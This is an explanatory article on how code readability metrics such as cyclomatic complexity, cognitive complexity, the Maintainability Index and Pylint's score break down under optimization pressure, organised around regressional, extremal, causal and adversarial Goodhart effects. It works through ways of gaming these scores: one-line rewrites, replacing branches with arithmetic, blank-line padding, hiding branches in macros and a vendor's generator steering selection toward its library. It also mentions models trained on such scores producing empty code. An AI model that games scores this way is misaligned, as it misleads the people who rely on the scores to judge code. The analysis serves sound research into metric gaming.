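# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in code readability metrics

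## Readability metrics and the four Goodhart effects

Code readability metrics are numbers that a program computes from source code and that people take as a sign of how easy the code is to understand. Some count lines or branches, some count style guide violations, and some come from statistical models of programmers' opinions. A Goodhart effect is the weakening or collapse of the link between a metric and what it stands for once somebody tries to improve the score. How far the link weakens may depend on optimization pressure, which is how hard a process searches for good scores. For example, a programmer might rewrite a function two or three times to get it under a limit, while a language model can write a thousand versions and return the one that scores best.

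Teams want an automatic score because human judgment is slow and expensive. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, put maintenance at over 70% of a software product's lifetime cost and cite earlier research finding that reading code takes more of that effort than any other activity. Their precedent was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level for ordinary prose. It needs little more than syllables per word and words per sentence, yet Microsoft Word includes it and the US Department of Defense requires many of its documents to meet a set grade. Buse and Weimer hoped for a similar score for software that would flag hard code, let managers watch a project over time, or "serve as a requirement for acceptance", which would turn the measurement into a target. Style rules became targets long ago. Wilson (2021), in *Three Papers on Readability*, observes that every well-run project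 has a style guide, usually a widely used one that checking tools support.

The goal behind all of this is comprehension: how correctly and quickly a human reader can work out what code does. An experimenter can measure it by asking people what a function returns and timing their answers. Readability in much of the research literature is a different thing. Buse and Weimer define it as a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand, and Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, describe it as a perceived barrier that a programmer has to get over before working with the code. People can find code pleasant to look at and still misread it. A metric that predicts opinions is therefore two steps away from comprehension, and even the first step is imperfect. (Wilson also reports a study in which none of 121 metrics captured how well developers understood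 code.)

### How the metrics work

The Python function below adds up a delivery surcharge. Items over 20 kilograms cost 5 each if the customer is a member and the item is not fragile, and 15 each otherwise.

```python
def shipping_cost(order, customer):
    cost = 0
    for item in order:
        if item.weight > 20:
            if customer.is_member and not item.fragile:
                cost += 5
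            else:
                cost += 15
    return cost
```

The simplest metric is length. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for the Python measuring tool Radon, distinguishes total lines, source lines (which exclude blanks and comments) and logical lines, each of which holds exactly one statement. `shipping_cost` has 9 source lines but 8 logical lines, because `else` belongs to the `if` above it.

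Companies were limiting program length by the 1970s. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, mentions a 50-line limit at IBM and a two-page limit at TRW, and objects that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive IF statements can have 33.5 million distinct paths. McCabe's alternative was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. To compute it, draw the program as a graph in which each node is a block of code and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. Then

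v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. McCabe also proved a shortcut for structured programs: count the decisions and add one. A compound condition such as `a and b` counts as two decisions, since a programmer could write it as two nested IFs. In `shipping_cost` the decisions are the `for`, the two `if`s and the `and`, so its cyclomatic complexity is 5. The graph agrees. With a node for each condition it has 11 edges and 8 nodes, and 11 − 8 + 2 = 5.

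McCabe advised projects to keep the cyclomatic complexity of every module at 10 or below, a "reasonable, but not magical" limit, and exempted long case statements. The purpose was as much to make code testable as to make it readable, since the metric counts the independent paths a tester has to cover. Adding statements that don't branch leaves the score unchanged, and so does nesting, so five `if`s in a row score the same as five `if`s inside one another.

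Maurice Halstead's metrics, from 1977, disregard control flow and count symbols. Operators are things like `+=` and `>`, and operands are the names and values they act on. If N is the total number of operators and operands, and η the number of distinct ones, then Halstead volume is

V = N log₂ η

which is roughly the number of bits needed to write the program down naively. The statement `cost += 5` has one operator and two operands, all different, so V = 3 × log₂ 3, or about 4.75. The result for a whole function depends on what a tool treats as an operator. Posnett and colleagues, for instance, include methods.

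The Maintainability Index combines all of these. In its basic form,

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

where G is cyclomatic complexity and L is lines of code, and higher is meant to be better. The odd-looking constants come from a regression. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, tells the story. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister took a number of Hewlett-Packard systems in C and Pascal, none longer than 10,000 lines, and collected engineers' ratings of each on a scale from 1 to 100. They computed 40 metrics for the same systems and looked for the combination that best fitted the ratings. They presented the index in 1992, and Microsoft's Visual Studio has shipped it since 2007 with the same constants, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

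Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 11.2 points on the original scale and doubling the volume lowers it by 3.6, while ten extra decisions lower it by only 2.3. Van Deursen's main complaint is that the ingredients all correlate with size, so a team might as well count lines. The Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe a complicated formula for LOC* (2025) makes the same criticism of the ingredients themselves. Radon's version of the index also has a term for comments, 50 sin(√(2.4C)), where C is the percentage of comment lines converted to radians. The term does not depend on what the comments say. It grows until about 59% of the lines are comments, at which point it adds 50 points on the original scale, enough to offset a twentyfold increase in length.

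Cognitive complexity is a more recent attempt to fix McCabe's measure. G. Ann Campbell designed it at SonarSource, the company behind the SonarQube analyzer, and set out its rules in *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021). Each break in the top-to-bottom flow of the code adds one point: an `if`, an `else`, a loop, a `catch`, a jump to a label, or a method that calls itself. A run of the same logical operator adds one point however long it is, and a `switch` adds one point however many cases it has. Loops, `if`s, `switch`es and `catch`es add a further point for every level of nesting around them. Campbell's main example compares two methods that each have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The first sums prime numbers with two nested loops and has a cognitive complexity of 7, while the second turns a number into a word with a `switch` and has a cognitive complexity of 1.

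For `shipping_cost` the count goes like this:

| Code | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `for item in order` | 1 | loop |
| `if item.weight > 20` | 2 | condition, plus one level of nesting |
| `if customer.is_member ...` | 3 | condition, plus two levels of nesting |
| `and` | 1 | one run of a logical operator |
| `else` | 1 | no nesting penalty for `else` |
| Total | 8 | |

Three of the 8 points come from nesting alone. The compiler project Clang implements the same metric in its checking tool for C and C++, and its *readability-function-cognitive-complexity* check has a default limit of 25. *Automatizing Software Cognitive Complexity Reduction* says the metric is spreading quickly through industry because SonarQube is so popular. SonarSource expected people to work to the number. In *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, Campbell wrote: "If we measure it, you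 will try to improve it". The rules deliberately leave out constructs that make code easier to read, so that chasing the score would lead to better code. Few metrics address Goodhart effects so explicitly, but whether this approach works is an empirical question.

An analyzer is a program that reports style and quality violations without running the code. The usual metric is the number of violations, sometimes scaled by size. Pylint, an analyzer for Python, sorts its messages into types that include conventions, refactoring suggestions, warnings and errors, and computes a score out of ten:

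10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactors + conventions) / statements

with a floor of zero. A single convention message about `shipping_cost`, say for a missing description, would give 10 − 10 × 1/8 = 8.75. Eight more statements of harmless padding would lift the score to about 9.4 with the fault still in place.

Learned models are trained on people's ratings. Buse and Weimer showed 100 short Java snippets, 7.7 lines long on average, to 120 students, who rated each from 1 to 5. They then recorded surface features of each snippet, such as line length, the number of identifiers (names) per line, indentation, blank lines, comments, brackets and loops. They trained a classifier to separate the better-rated snippets from the worse-rated, and the probability it assigns to "more readable" is the score. Average line length and identifiers per line accounted for much of the predictive power. Loops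 and `if`s accounted for little, which fits the design, since Buse and Weimer chose snippets of three simple statements to exclude the difficulty of the underlying task, and so their score is meant to measure something different from McCabe's.

Posnett and colleagues got better predictions of the same ratings from three variables:

z = 8.87 − 0.033 V + 0.40 Lines − 1.5 Entropy

Entropy here measures how evenly the snippet's characters are distributed, and 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z into the probability that the snippet is readable. The coefficient on lines is positive, which means that for a given amount of content, the students preferred code that was more spread out. Taken literally, the formula also means that ten blank lines raise z by about 4, enough to move a snippet from a 12% to an 88% chance of being readable.

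The newest metric is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate code. It has no published counting rule, and its ratings can change with the model and the wording of the prompt.

### The four effects

A lower number is supposed to mean easier code for length, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, cognitive complexity and violation counts, and a higher number is supposed to mean easier code for the Maintainability Index, Pylint's score and the learned models. General discussions of Goodhart effects assume that larger values are better, so to apply them to complexity or length, the metric has to be negated. An extreme score then belongs to a function with hardly any branches or hardly any lines. Such metrics also have a minimum, which is 1 for cyclomatic complexity and 0 for cognitive complexity.

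Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) refined the definitions and divided some of them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

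Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for its error, so the goal improves less than the metric does. Suppose ten programmers each write `shipping_cost` and the team keeps the version with the lowest cognitive complexity. That version is probably simpler than most, but the counting rules probably also happened to favor it, for example because it looks up the fee in a table where the others use an `if`. Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid. When none of the other three is present, the best-scoring version is still the best guess at the most readable one.

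With extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual cases in which the observed relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Among the functions people normally write, shorter ones may well be easier to follow. A search for the fewest possible lines ends somewhere else:

```python
def shipping_cost(order, customer):
    return sum(5 if customer.is_member and not item.fragile else 15 for item in order if item.weight > 20)
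```

This gives the same results in 2 lines. Its cyclomatic complexity is still 5, but its cognitive complexity falls from 8 to 2 on a literal reading of Campbell's list, because the list includes the conditional expression and the `and` but not a loop inside an expression. The reader still has to follow all the original decisions, now on a single line of more than 100 characters.

People can also apply a metric outside the range of its training data without optimizing it. Posnett and colleagues applied the Buse and Weimer model, which was trained on snippets of 4 to 11 lines, to whole functions from Lucene, an open-source search library. The model rated every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable, but they thought it quite unlikely that all of those functions were.

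Causal Goodhart is the failure of a direct change in the metric to change the goal, because the metric was not what caused the goal. Functions with many branches are often hard to read because the job they do is complicated, and cutting up the function leaves the job as it was. Here is `shipping_cost` in two pieces:

```python
def shipping_cost(order, customer):
    cost = 0
    for item in order:
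        if item.weight > 20:
            cost += helper_2(item, customer)
    return cost

def helper_2(item, customer):
    if customer.is_member and not item.fragile:
        return 5
    return 15
```

| Version | Source lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Single expression | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Two functions | 6 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 |

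Both functions now score well below the original, but the reader still has to learn the same rules, in two places, and `helper_2` is a useless name. Renaming it `heavy_item_fee` would probably help a lot without changing any number in the table. Splitting functions this way throughout a codebase creates another problem. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a programmer's newsletter essay, warns that too many functions can obscure the code and the flow of data even when each one is easy to read.

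Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own, who improves the metric in ways that do not serve the goal it is meant to track. Clang's checker has an option to skip code inside macros, which are named pieces of text that the compiler pastes into the program. If that option is on, a contractor who gets paid when the checker stops giving warnings could move the worst branches into macros and leave the program as tangled as before. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who had a conflicting goal all along from agents who, like the contractor, acquire one through an incentive. They name the second case after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

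Garrabrant says the causal effect can be recognized because it goes away when people only choose among existing options by their scores and do not act to change the scores. Choosing the best-scoring of ten finished functions therefore cannot produce the effect, but it can occur when a programmer is told to reduce one function's complexity. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good example involving AI, since most AI systems then did not act in settings where the problem would arise. A code generator that receives its own complexity score and rewrites the function to lower it is now an obvious candidate.

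Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effects often occur together. A reader cannot always tell from finished code which of them produced it. The single-expression version of `shipping_cost` could be the highest-scoring of thousands of candidates. It could also have been written by a programmer who believed that fewer lines are easier to read, or by one who knew otherwise but wanted to pass the check. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to know how the code was produced and, in the last case, what the programmer intended.

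## What theory predicts as pressure on a metric rises

The simplest model of a readability metric is

M = G + ξ

where M is the metric (with its sign flipped if lower numbers are better), G is comprehension and ξ is an error unrelated to G. Manheim and Garrabrant use it, with normally distributed error, as their model of the regressional effect. If comprehension is normal too, then the usefulness of the metric comes down to one number, its correlation with comprehension, ρ. A candidate that scores k standard deviations above average has an expected comprehension ρk standard deviations above average.

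Take ρ = 0.3. This is only an illustration, since measured correlations vary a lot between metrics and studies. The error then has about ten times the variance of comprehension. Now let a generator write n versions of a function independently, and let a script keep the one with the best score, a procedure called best-of-n. The winner's expected score, in standard deviations, is

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

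where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form of this integral. A shortcut from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* is (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. It is slightly high for four candidates, at 1.04 against 1.03 in a University of Washington table, and very close for larger numbers.

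| Candidates | Expected gain in the metric | Expected gain in comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 |

In this model, comprehension keeps rising as candidates are added, but each further gain takes many more of them. Picking the best of a thousand candidates with a metric that has a 0.3 correlation with comprehension achieves slightly less than picking the best of four with a perfect measure. The winner of the thousand also looks much better than it is. It outscores a fresh random version 99.9% of the time but is easier to understand only about 76% of the time.

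The correlation is weaker among code selected for high scores, at about 0.13 within the top 10% and about 0.10 within the top 1%. It shrinks because a strict filter removes most of the variation in scores. Someone who audited only the code that passed might wrongly conclude that the metric had stopped working.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests correcting the overestimate by selecting with one metric, then estimating the true value with a second metric whose errors are independent of the first's. Readability metrics are badly suited to this because most of them correlate with size, so if one overrates a function, the others may well overrate it too.

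### Measuring pressure

Counting candidates is one way to express optimization pressure. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected output has moved from what the generator would normally write. For each possible program, take the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made it, then average over the programs that selection actually returns. For best-of-n the usual formula is

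KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. A developer who tries three versions and keeps the best gets 0.43. A generator that tries a thousand gets 5.9, and one that tries a million gets 12.8. By this measure the thousand-candidate search applies about 14 times the developer's pressure, which is a lot less than the raw counts suggest. In the normal model the metric's gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so the difference in results is smaller still: 0.25 standard deviations of comprehension for the developer and 0.97 for the generator.

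Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples the model draws, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, because after a few draws it has almost certainly found the better output and more draws cannot improve on it. The formula is accurate when every output is so unlikely that the samples rarely repeat.

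Ties can limit how much pressure a search applies to a metric that takes whole-number values. Suppose a tenth of the versions a generator writes tie for the lowest cyclomatic complexity. After about fifty candidates, the search nearly always returns a random member of that tenth, and the divergence from the generator's original distribution levels off at log 10, or about 2.3. A million candidates would apply hardly any more pressure than fifty. The Maintainability Index has many more possible values, so a longer search can keep finding improvements.

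Neither measure works for comparing different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model toward higher scores, and found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement. They point out that a model can change in ways that don't affect the score, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. The same caution applies to the developer above, because people don't write versions at random. A developer who knows the counting rules can put a whole function on one line at the first attempt, while a generator sampling ordinary code might not do so in a million attempts. The number of tries therefore understates the pressure when a person or program exploits the metric's rules.

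Pressure also depends on where the target is set, because once code passes a threshold there is no further reason to improve its score. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) explains that Visual Studio rates everything from 20 to 100 as green because the team wanted to flag only really suspicious code, and Microsoft still uses those bands. A 200-line function with a cyclomatic complexity of 20 and a Halstead volume of 5,000 scores 21, which is still green. A team that only has to stay green is therefore under very little pressure, unlike a generator told to maximize the same index.

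### Errors with heavy tails

Under the normal model, optimizing the metric does relatively little harm because very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept M = G + ξ with independent error but tried other distributions. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the metric is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

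In the simplest case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential, the expected goal rises to a plateau, because beyond a certain score the metric carries no information about the goal. If the error follows a power law, so that huge values are uncommon but not negligible, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply to what it would be without selection. It falls because power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A less comprehensible candidate needs a larger error to reach the same score, and when it gets one, it tends to overshoot by more. Among candidates with high scores, the highest therefore tend to go to the less comprehensible ones.

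For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough lower limit of √(1/ρ² − 1) on the fraction of candidates to keep, where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the goal. Even a correlation of 0.9 means keeping about the top half, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.3 the limit exceeds 300%, which would rule out any selection, but they derived it for small errors, so it shouldn't be taken literally there.

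If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the metric remains excellent under any amount of selection. In one of their examples, where both tails are heavy, the harm appears only when somebody selects the top one in four million, so an experiment with a thousand candidates would not reveal it. They also simulated a content recommender whose designers had underestimated how addictive it was. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest metric had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

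Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error is independent of the goal. When both are normal, the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high bar m is roughly

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The quantity a + c is the covariance between goal and metric. So in the normal case any positive correlation is enough for selection to keep helping, even as the correlation among the survivors goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

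In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is low, and strong selection drives the goal down to its minimum. The decline is faster when the tail is lighter. With a tail exponent of 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter, and with an exponent of 5, to about a sixteenth. The outcome therefore depends on both how often large errors occur and which programs have them.

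Cyclomatic complexity cannot fall below 1, which limits how good a score it can give. A very large error in a function's favor can therefore only mean that the function is much harder to understand than its score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this point about any metric without a long upper tail, though they admit it is somewhat speculative. For readability, the question becomes how bad a program with a perfect score can be.

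### Leaving the observed range

Extremal Goodhart has two versions in Manheim and Garrabrant's account. In model insufficiency, somebody fits a simple relationship over a limited range and selection moves outside it. For example, if shorter functions are easier to read among functions of 20 to 200 lines, a straight line may fit the data well, and if extended it implies that a function of no lines is the easiest of all. In a change of regime the relationship itself switches at some point a:

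G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

For line counts, *a* might be the length below which a programmer can save lines only by packing several steps into one expression. More data from ordinary functions could reveal the first problem, since the true curve probably bends a little inside the observed range, but it would not reveal the second.

In Garrabrant's mathematical example in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a limit on what is possible is enough to make the goal fall at high metric values, even if the underlying relationship doesn't change. The metric and the goal, here comprehension, are correlated normal variables, but no candidate can lie outside a circle around the average. With a correlation of 0.3 and a radius of 4 standard deviations (an arbitrary choice), the boundary excludes so few candidates that the correlation in the whole population hardly changes. Expected comprehension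 rises with the metric until the metric is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, where expected comprehension is 0.83 standard deviations above average. A search through several hundred candidates gets about that far. At a metric of 3.9, which takes a few hundred thousand candidates, expected comprehension has dropped to 0.28. At 4, the only possible point has exactly average comprehension, so the whole benefit of the search is gone.

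For such cases, Garrabrant advises choosing an option with a high score but not the highest, for instance by picking at random from the top few percent. A more general theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar implication. An agent with limited capabilities can improve on the status quo by optimizing an imperfect objective, but a sufficiently capable agent optimizing it causes a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. Its catastrophes are much more severe than unreadable code, and the theorem does not establish where the turning point lies for any real metric.

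Gao and colleagues measured such a curve in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" language model with 6 billion parameters, trained to score answers to written prompts, stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

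R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d). They worked out the first formula from searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion, so sampling alone degrades a program slowly.

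Gao and colleagues attributed part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and most of the decline, which β controls, to extremal Goodhart. β shrank as the proxies grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues judged the models of 2022 too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the fitted curves might no longer hold once that changed. The experiment used prose answers, with a model as the judge. It shows that a learned score can follow a rise-and-fall curve, but how a fixed formula like cyclomatic complexity fails depends on its counting rules.

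### Changing the score directly

The effects described so far involve choosing among finished programs. Causal Goodhart starts when someone changes the code or the process that produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places to intervene.

One kind of intervention acts on a shared cause of the score and comprehension. For example, difficult tasks tend to produce code that has many branches and is hard to understand. If a manager gives a team only easy tasks, both the scores and comprehension improve, but the remaining differences in score indicate less about comprehension because task difficulty, the main thing that connected them, no longer varies. Another kind acts on an intermediary between ease of explanation and the score. Programmers may comment code more readily when it is easy to explain, and the comments raise the score. If a rule requires a comment on every function, the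 presence of comments no longer indicates anything about the code. In metric manipulation, somebody changes only the score, as in the earlier example of padding a file with harmless statements to raise its Pylint score.

In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three causal structures, including a shared cause. They conclude that a model's metric and goal can end up misaligned if it learns without taking the causal structure into account.

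Shared causes also create a problem for best-of-n, even though it involves no intervention. Studies usually measure correlations across many functions whose tasks vary in difficulty, but a thousand generated versions of `shipping_cost` all do the same task. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of an ignored shared cause, the metric and the goal each equal a common factor plus independent noise, so their correlation is zero when the common factor is fixed. If task difficulty accounts for the whole correlation of 0.3, the gains in the table above disappear, and choosing the best-scoring of a million versions is no better than choosing at random. Manheim and Garrabrant class this with the extremal effect because the regime has changed. For selecting among versions of the same function, the relevant correlation is the one *within* tasks.

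Adversarial Goodhart adds a second party. Manheim and Garrabrant link one version to Campbell's law, after the social scientist Donald Campbell (no connection with cognitive complexity), who wrote that the more people use an indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". In their model the regulator's metric and the agent's metric are

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X

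where G_R and G_A are the goals of the regulator and the agent, and X is the error in the regulator's metric. The agent moves first and promotes candidates with a high M_A. Imagine a vendor whose code generator submits versions of each function to a team that always accepts the least complex. The vendor wants the team to depend on its paid library. It arranges for the versions with misleadingly low scores to be the ones that call the library, and the team's own selection does the rest.

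In the cobra effect, the regulator rewards good scores, so the agent's goal becomes its original goal plus the regulator's metric (G_A + M_R). The agent may then change another cause of the metric that nobody was watching, such as the number of filler statements. Or it may search harder among ordinary candidates, which makes the regressional and extremal effects worse without any intervention.

Pressure makes an adversary's job easier because, as Garrabrant notes, a few cases with extreme scores are easier to manipulate than all cases. A vendor must tamper with many submissions to have much influence when a team accepts the best half of a thousand, but if the team accepts only the top one, a single submission with an unbeatable score is enough. Garrabrant suggests keeping the metric secret, which is hardly possible when it is a published standard.

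### The best-scoring program for each metric

The counting rules are public, so we can work out where unlimited pressure would lead. If the code does not have to work, most of the answers are trivial. An empty file has the fewest lines and no violations. Code without branches has the minimum cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, regardless of what it does or how long it is. Halstead volume is zero for any program built from a single repeated symbol, since log₂ 1 = 0.

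The Maintainability Index goes further, because it has no upper limit for short code. The logarithm in its length term falls without bound as the number of lines approaches zero. Halving a function's length adds 11.2 points, whether that means deleting 100 lines out of 200 or one line out of two, so the gain per deleted line is greatest when few lines remain. Removing all four decisions from `shipping_cost` while keeping its length and volume would add 0.9 points, while putting it on one line would add 35.6.

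One test case in rust-code-analysis, an open-source measuring tool, is a Python function that does nothing. The function scores 151.2 on the original scale and 88.4 out of 100 on Visual Studio's. `shipping_cost` scores between 62 and 67 on Visual Studio's scale, depending on which symbols a tool counts toward its volume. The formula gives infinity for an empty file, and big-code-analysis, a later tool, has a special rule that returns 0 instead. This rule takes the empty file off the top of the ranking but doesn't change the do-nothing function's score.

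Averaging provides another way to raise the index. According to Van Deursen, the original index uses the average length, volume and complexity per module, which tends to hide the worst parts. Adding nine do-nothing functions alongside the 200-line function that scored 21 raises the index computed from the averages to 51.

A requirement that the code work rules out the empty file, though only as reliably as the tests that enforce it. (Some models trained on such scores have in fact produced empty code.) It leaves plenty of room for strange programs. This version of `shipping_cost` gives the same results as the original, provided that the order is a list and the yes-or-no values are Python booleans:

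```python
def fee(item, member):
    return (item.weight > 20) * (15 - 10 * member * (1 - item.fragile))

def shipping_cost(order, customer):
    return sum(map(fee, order, [customer.is_member] * len(order)))
```

Python treats true as 1 and false as 0, so multiplication can replace every condition. Both functions have a cyclomatic complexity of 1 under Radon's published rules and a cognitive complexity of 0 under Campbell's, the lowest possible scores. Most readers would probably find the original easier to read.

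| Metric | Best score with no other requirement | Best score if the code must work |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Empty file | One dense expression on one line |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Anything without branches | Conditions turned into arithmetic or table lookups |
| Cognitive complexity | Anything without branches | The same |
| Halstead volume | Empty file, or one repeated symbol | Fewest possible symbols, with names reused for unrelated things |
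| Maintainability Index | Empty file | One line with few symbols, plus whatever share of comments the tool favors |
| Pylint's score | Any code without violations | Code without violations, or faulty code with endless clean padding |
| Posnett and colleagues' model | Endless blank lines | Working code followed by endless blank lines |
| LLM judge | Unknown without a search | Unknown without a search |

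Reusing names lowers Halstead volume. A function with 60 symbols, 24 of them distinct, has a volume of 275. If the programmer reuses variables so that only 16 symbols are distinct, the volume falls to 240, but a reader has to keep track of what each variable currently means. Longer, more descriptive names do not change the volume.

An optimizer targeting the Maintainability Index would learn to write different amounts of comments depending on which tool computed the index. In Radon's version, a file in which half the lines are comments gains about 50 points on the original scale. In big-code-analysis, the same file *loses* about 50 points, because the tool puts the comment percentage into the same sine function without first converting it to radians. A comment share of about 1% is among the highest-scoring in that tool.

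Some of the extremes contradict each other. The Maintainability Index gives its best scores to code on one line, while Posnett and colleagues' model gives its best scores to code on as many lines as possible. Requiring good scores on both would rule out some of the most extreme programs. It wouldn't help much with metrics that fail in the same direction, as cyclomatic and cognitive complexity do here. *Automatizing Software Cognitive Complexity Reduction* shows that automatically lowering the cognitive complexity score of working code is already a practical aim.

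### Telling the effects apart

Researchers could test this by running best-of-n searches of increasing size and having people read the winners. If only the regressional effect is present, comprehension should keep improving, by an amount that the correlation within tasks predicts. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 should add 0.44 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 80 functions in each group, before allowing for differences between readers. If comprehension levels off or falls, something else is affecting it, but not necessarily the extremal effect, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang got the same curve from independent errors with heavy tails.

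Under extremal Goodhart, a metric should predict comprehension among versions with ordinary scores and stop predicting it beyond the range that earlier studies covered. If the metric also fails at ordinary scores when the task is held constant, then it was never suitable for choosing between versions, and extreme pressure did not cause the failure.

A test for the causal effect compares two functions that do the same job and have the same score, one selected from many candidates and the other edited until it reached that score. If the selected code is easier to understand than the original and the edited code is not, the edits change the score without changing the properties that made the score informative.

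Adversarial Goodhart is the hardest to establish. An experimenter can run the same generator with and without telling it that its score counts, or reward it on one metric and evaluate it on a second, undisclosed one. If the misleading code appears only when the generator is told about the score, its pursuit of the score is part of the cause. But a generator that was trying to make code readable and trusted the metric would do the same. The experimenter still needs evidence that the generator had a goal other than readability, or that it knew its changes would not help a reader.

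These overlaps are one reason people dispute the categories. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law, because if a higher score still means better code on average, the measure is still a good one, with the same imperfections as before. The post concedes that the correlation usually falls among the top candidates, but questions whether Garrabrant meant this. It also objects that the adversarial category is too broad and is defined by who is involved, whereas the regressional and extremal categories are defined statistically.

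Manheim replied that the joint paper with Garrabrant had already acknowledged that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. In later work, Manheim treats every multi-agent failure as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, bad code can be both extremal and adversarial. For example, a vendor who submits a branchless function to win a contract is using an extremal effect for adversarial reasons.

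The objection to the regressional category is stronger for readability metrics. The regressional effect is always present, so a team learns nothing new by finding it. A team can usefully check whether comprehension is lower than the level predicted from the correlation.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes sorting failures by what the optimizer got wrong. Overlooking task difficulty as a shared cause is an error of structure, treating a curved relationship as linear is an error of function, and assuming normal errors when they have heavy tails is an error about randomness. Each can arise because the optimizer learned something false, the world changed afterward, or the optimizer's own action changed it. This scheme is tidier and shows more directly what a team would have to measure. But it has no separate category for a generator that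 games its score, which it groups with unintended changes in the world.

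## Correlation studies on code written by people

The size of the regressional effect depends on how closely a metric tracks comprehension before anybody optimizes it. To estimate this, researchers give programmers existing code, test how well they understand it and correlate the results with the code's scores on the metric. The estimates vary a lot, partly because comprehension has several aspects and partly because programmers differ widely.

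### Single metrics and individual readers

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 metrics in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, but did not include cognitive complexity. They computed 105 of the metrics from the code itself, such as length, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and the features behind the learned readability models. Another 11 described the documentation, and five described the reader's experience and the popularity of the libraries in the code.

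The study used 50 methods from ten popular Java systems. Each method had between 30 and 70 lines, excluding blank lines and comments, and an algorithm picked methods whose metric scores differed as much as possible. The readers were 38 bachelor's students, 9 master's students, 3 doctoral students and 13 professional developers. Each reader received up to eight methods and could look up the methods these called or search the web. When a reader clicked the "I understood the method" button, the code disappeared and three questions followed: what a name in the code meant, what a call to another part of the system was for, and why the method used some external component. This produced 444 evaluations, about nine per method.

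Scalabrino and colleagues derived six measures from them:

- whether the reader claimed to understand the method
- how long the reader took to reach that point
- the share of questions the reader answered correctly
- whether that share was at least half
- a combination of correctness and speed
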